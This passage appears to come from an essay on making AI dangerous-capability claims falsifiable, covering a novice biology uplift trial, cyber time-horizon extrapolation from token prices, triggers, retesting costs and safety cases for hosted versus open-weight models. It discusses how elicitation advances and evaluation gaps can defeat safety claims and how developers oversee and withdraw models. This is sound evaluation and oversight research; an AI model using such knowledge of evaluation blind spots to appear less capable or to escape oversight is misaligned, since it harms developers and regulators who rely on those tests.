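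This many conditions could make it impossible to prove the developer wrong. If a claim covers only "the methods we tested", a later success with any other method doesn't refute it, and readers have learned nothing about the risk. To prevent this, the developer should state what result would refute the claim. In the example, anyone who gets M to complete 8-hour tasks on the testers' budget before the end date, by any method, has refuted it. Barrett and colleagues want Google DeepMind's safety case to explain what behaviour would invalidate it. They think this is especially necessary because the safety case relies on the model having little awareness of its own situation, and the company is likely to develop that awareness because it makes a product more useful.

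### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers sometimes state most of these parts, but readers leave them out when repeating the finding. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put the date of the models in their title, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

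The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

In its short form, the finding becomes "AI does not help novices do dangerous biology". A fuller version would be:

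> Between June 26 and August 22, 2025, novices using the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI did not complete three core laboratory tasks significantly more often than novices using only the internet (4 of 77 compared with 5 of 76). They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, after four hours of training in using AI, and the models had no safety classifiers. The result makes it unlikely that AI raised their success rate by a factor of more than 2.6. It does not cover expert users, special software built around the models, or later models.

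Everything in this version comes from the paper, but it still lacks two parts of a full claim. One is the danger level. If doubling novices' success rate would be dangerous, the trial cannot rule out an increase of that size. Because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the danger level were a threefold increase, the result would be moderately reassuring.

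Other results from the trial suggest AI helped somewhat. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The methods also limit what the result can show. No participant used more than 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, which is less than the lowest budget AISI uses for a single attempt at a cyber task. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Such light use may be realistic for beginners, but Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

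The choice of task matters just as much. In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. Both findings can be right, since the first study measured work at a laboratory bench. But the short form of the first finding contradicts the second because it doesn't mention the task.

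The claim also lacks an end date. The record of what happened in the summer of 2025 will not go out of date, but the conclusion that AI gives novices little help in the laboratory applies only to models like those in the trial. Participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before, when most of the work was already done. The conclusion already needed a new test when the paper appeared in February 2026, and the trial does not support applying it to the models of December 2026.

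### From a price trend to an end date

For a capability that improves steadily with the inference budget, a developer can calculate an end date. Take AISI's estimate that a twentyfold increase in budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, raises the time horizon from 2 to 14 hours, and treat it as a description of model M. If the horizon *h* follows a power law in the budget *b*, then

*h*(*b*) = 2 · (*b* / 2.5 million)^α, where α = ln(14/2) / ln(50/2.5) ≈ 0.65.

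Reaching the danger level of 8 hours means multiplying the horizon by 4, which takes 4^(1/0.65) ≈ 8.5 times the budget, or about 21 million tokens. If token prices halve every *H* months, a fixed sum of money buys 8.5 times as many tokens after

*H* · log₂ 8.5 ≈ 3.1 *H* months.

With *H* = 6, that is a little over 18 months.

The result depends heavily on *H*, and published price trends disagree because they measure different things. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a similar rough figure. In its example, one model needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and a newer one needed about 5 million in December. Much of the saving therefore came from replacing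 the model, which does not make model M cheaper to run.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved about every 13 months for the cheapest models and every 19 months for the middle price class, but followed no steady trend for the most expensive models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The average price that American businesses paid per token fell 41% between March and early September 2026, partly because developers cut prices and partly because customers switched to simpler models.

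| Price trend | Halving time | End date for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 6 months | 18 months |
| Fixed benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 4 to 5 months | 11 to 16 months |
| Average price paid by businesses (Roytburg) | about 8 months | 2 years |
| Cheapest class of models (Du) | 13 months | 3.4 years |
| Middle class of models (Du) | 19 months | 4.8 years |

The claim about M depends on the price of one unchanged model, which none of these trends tracks. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes that developers of closed models tend not to change the prices of older ones. If M's price stays the same, the claim will never end because of falling prices. But prices can also drop suddenly. Roytburg reports that OpenAI has cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since launch. After a cut of that size, the same budget buys five times as many tokens, which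 on the curve above would raise M's horizon from 2 hours to 5.7. The developer of a hosted model sets the price and can check the claim before lowering it, so a price cut works better as a trigger than as part of a forecast.

The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because anyone can run the model on cheaper hardware or with more efficient software. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts the hardware trend behind falling prices at 30% to 45% a year, much slower than the trends for a fixed benchmark score.

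### Richer attackers and better methods

The calculation also assumes that the attacker will never spend more than the testers did, which is a worse problem than the uncertain price trend. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost at most $60 each. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens cost $3 and 21 million cost about $25. Someone willing to spend $25 on an attempt does not have to wait 18 months for prices to fall, so the claim about M would hold for almost no attackers.

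A developer can avoid this by choosing the end date first and testing with the budget that the actor will be able to afford by then. Suppose the actor can spend $1,000 per attempt, token prices halve every six months, and the claim is to last a year. By the end of that year, $1,000 will buy four times as many tokens as it does today, so the developer should test with $4,000 worth of tokens at current prices. If the model still falls short, the claim depends on a price forecast but no longer on an extrapolated curve. The larger test is more expensive. AISI is developing ways to forecast large-budget results from cheaper runs, but it is not yet clear whether such forecasts can be reliable.

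Price trends can't predict new methods, and a moderate improvement would use up the margin quickly. If someone published a scaffold that doubled M's horizon at every budget, the end date in the example would move from 18 months to 9. A scaffold that quadrupled the horizon would end the claim the same day. The calculated date is therefore the latest that a developer could defend, and the margin has to cover anything that happens before then.

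The size of the margin is a matter of judgement. Davidson and colleagues' survey gives some idea of scale, since most of the techniques they studied improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. A developer that retested its own older models, as the Census Bureau did with its 2010 tables, would have better evidence than a general survey provides.

### Key strengths with end dates

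Any end date is partly arbitrary, but cryptographers have published such dates for years, and their experience suggests that the dates can still be useful.

The US standards agency NIST rates encryption by how much work the best known attack takes. A strength of 112 bits means that attack takes about 2¹¹² operations. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020) accepts 112 bits for protecting data until the end of 2030 and requires at least 128 bits after that. A file encrypted in 2028 that has to stay secret for ten years needs a strength that NIST accepts in 2038, because someone can copy the encrypted file in 2028 and decrypt it later.

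These dates are partly a matter of convenience. In a 2024 draft, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, NIST proposed discouraging 112-bit versions of widely used public-key methods after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. The extra five years were meant to let organisations move directly to methods designed to resist quantum computers, and did not reflect a discovery that the old methods were stronger. But a published date still gave everyone years of notice, and people who wanted to keep using the old methods after it had to justify doing so. Without a date, critics have to prove that a method has become unsafe. Health-data experts who certify a release for two years shift the burden of proof in the same way.

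Cryptographers also have much larger margins. Going from 112 to 128 bits multiplies an attacker's work by 65,536, while the attacker in the model M example needs only 8.5 times as many tokens.

A new method may eliminate even a large margin. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had withstood two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 worth of computation. For a 128-bit key, this reduces the work of an attack from 2¹²⁸ operations to 2⁶⁴. If computers doubled in speed every two years, faster hardware alone would take 128 years to make up the same difference.

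Two years without a successful attack was therefore weak evidence about what a new kind of attacker would find. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). This was easy because nobody had deployed it yet.

### Triggers and the cost of testing again

The attack on HAWK came without warning, so even if HAWK had had users, an end date would not have helped them. A claim needs triggers for such events. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators decide in advance which events should make them reconsider a test and how they will respond. Examples include a change in the model and scores so high that the test no longer distinguishes between models.

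A trigger should go off while some margin remains. In the example, the developer reopens the claim when a known method raises M's horizon to 4 hours, one doubling above the test result and one below the danger level. "New developments in elicitation" would be a poor trigger because the developer could always argue that a development was too small to count.

Someone also has to notice the event that would trigger withdrawal. *Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests that evaluators watch public leaderboards and new research to see which techniques people are applying to similar models. This should catch most published methods, but people who discover an improvement may have reasons to keep it secret. The developer can look for some secret improvements by monitoring how customers use the model.

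*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes automating part of this work with a method from the self-driving car industry, where engineers attach measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case. If an indicator passes a set value, the software flags every claim that depends on it for a person to review. For model M, one indicator could be its best score on a set of cyber tasks that the developer reruns each month with the latest public scaffolds. Lee and colleagues would add a registry where oversight bodies could see what had changed between successive versions of a safety case.

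Automation mainly helps developers keep their records consistent. If a score changes, nobody has to remember which of 40 claims relied on it. But an indicator can respond only to what someone measures, so a scaffold that nobody runs on M will not trigger it. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the original argument still has to be right.

Testing at regular intervals catches some of what triggers miss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends scheduling tests by both elapsed time and growth in effective compute, and adding a safety margin for later improvements. It gave one company no credit for promising evaluations on an "ongoing basis" because the company had not said how often it would run them.

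The strongest practical objection is that retesting is expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that benchmarking costs had stayed level or risen even as the price of reaching a given score fell, because newer models are larger and use more tokens. Running one software benchmark on some models now costs thousands of dollars. People's time can cost more: six reviewers spent about four person-months on one round of comments on Google DeepMind's safety case. Few organisations could repeat a trial like Hong and colleagues' every six months.

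Tests differ so much in cost that a developer does not need to repeat them all on the same schedule. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt with a 50-million-token limit, five attempts at each of 78 cyber tasks would cost around $4,000. A leading AI company can afford that every month for every model it sells. It can save trials with human participants for when the cheap tests show a marked improvement. This works less well for biology, where the cheap tests are a poor guide to laboratory work, so developers may have to rely on larger margins. A company with too many old models to retest can stop offering some of them.

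### When a claim on a hosted model lapses

A lapsed claim may still be true, but nobody has recent evidence for it. The developer's interim response should therefore depend on the possible harm. If the capability could contribute to mass deaths, it makes sense to treat the model as dangerous until a new test shows otherwise. This was Anthropic's rule under its earlier policy when it could not rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold. For a lesser harm, a short extension with closer monitoring may be enough.

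*Safety case template for frontier AI* asks developers to write two protocols in advance. The revision protocol sets out how they will update their argument when circumstances change, and the emergency protocol sets out how they will quickly take the model offline if the argument fails. The paper also warns that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model that customers are paying for, and that harm may come faster than they can respond.

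Agreeing on a default beforehand leaves less room for delay. In the example, the restriction on cyber tasks takes effect unless the developer renews the claim, so doing nothing costs the developer money. *Safety Cases* goes further and recommends that independent auditors be able to revoke a system's certification. It also proposes that an outside team write a "risk case", the best argument that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to read alongside the developer's safety case. A risk case would be especially useful at renewal, when a developer that has sold the model for a year has strong reason to hope that the new test finds nothing.

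These measures work only while the model stays on the developer's servers, so the table includes theft of the parameters as a trigger. Even if the model stays there, the developer cannot take back help that users have already received.

### When the model is open-weight

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, its claim has to hold for every later year. *Safety case template for frontier AI* notes that safety cases for open models therefore need more foresight. The same test result can justify hosting a model but not publishing its parameters. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 10% chance that someone finds a method that brings a model to the danger level. A one-year claim about a hosted model then has a 10% chance of failing before the developer tests again. For an open-weight model, the chance that the claim fails within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

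An open-weight developer can still put an end date on its claim, but after release the date does little more than warn people. Once it passes, users and regulators know that they should no longer rely on the original finding, and the developer may decide not to publish a similar model. A better option is to wait until the end date before releasing the parameters. The developer could host the model for a year, let outsiders attack it, apply the methods that appear in that time, and publish the parameters only if the margin has held. Redwood Research doubts that any red team can stand in for the whole research community, but a year of outside attacks would at least involve some of that community while the developer can still decide against release. The drawbacks are that researchers and small companies have to wait, and that outsiders can't use some of their methods without the parameters.

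Defenders of open release can reply that an old model's hidden abilities soon stop mattering. If better models are freely available by 2029, an attacker has no reason to search for a dangerous capability in a model from 2026. This is a good argument, and it means few claims about open models have to hold for decades. The leading open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so a particular model may not be the attacker's best choice for long.

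However, the argument works only if someone else has already released something at least as dangerous. If governments or companies prevent such releases, the old model remains the best one available, and new methods for using it become more valuable. The argument also replaces a claim about what the model can do with a claim that the model adds little to the alternatives. For open models, the latter claim tends to become safer with time, because nobody can recall the alternatives either. But a developer has to make the claim on the day of release, when its model may be the strongest one available.

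Later findings about an old model can also show how good its developer's tests were. If researchers in 2028 find that a model from 2026 could do something its developer had ruled out, the discovery may add little to what attackers can do by then. But the developer will probably have used similar tests and margins on the models it is selling in 2028, so it should reopen its claims about those models as well.
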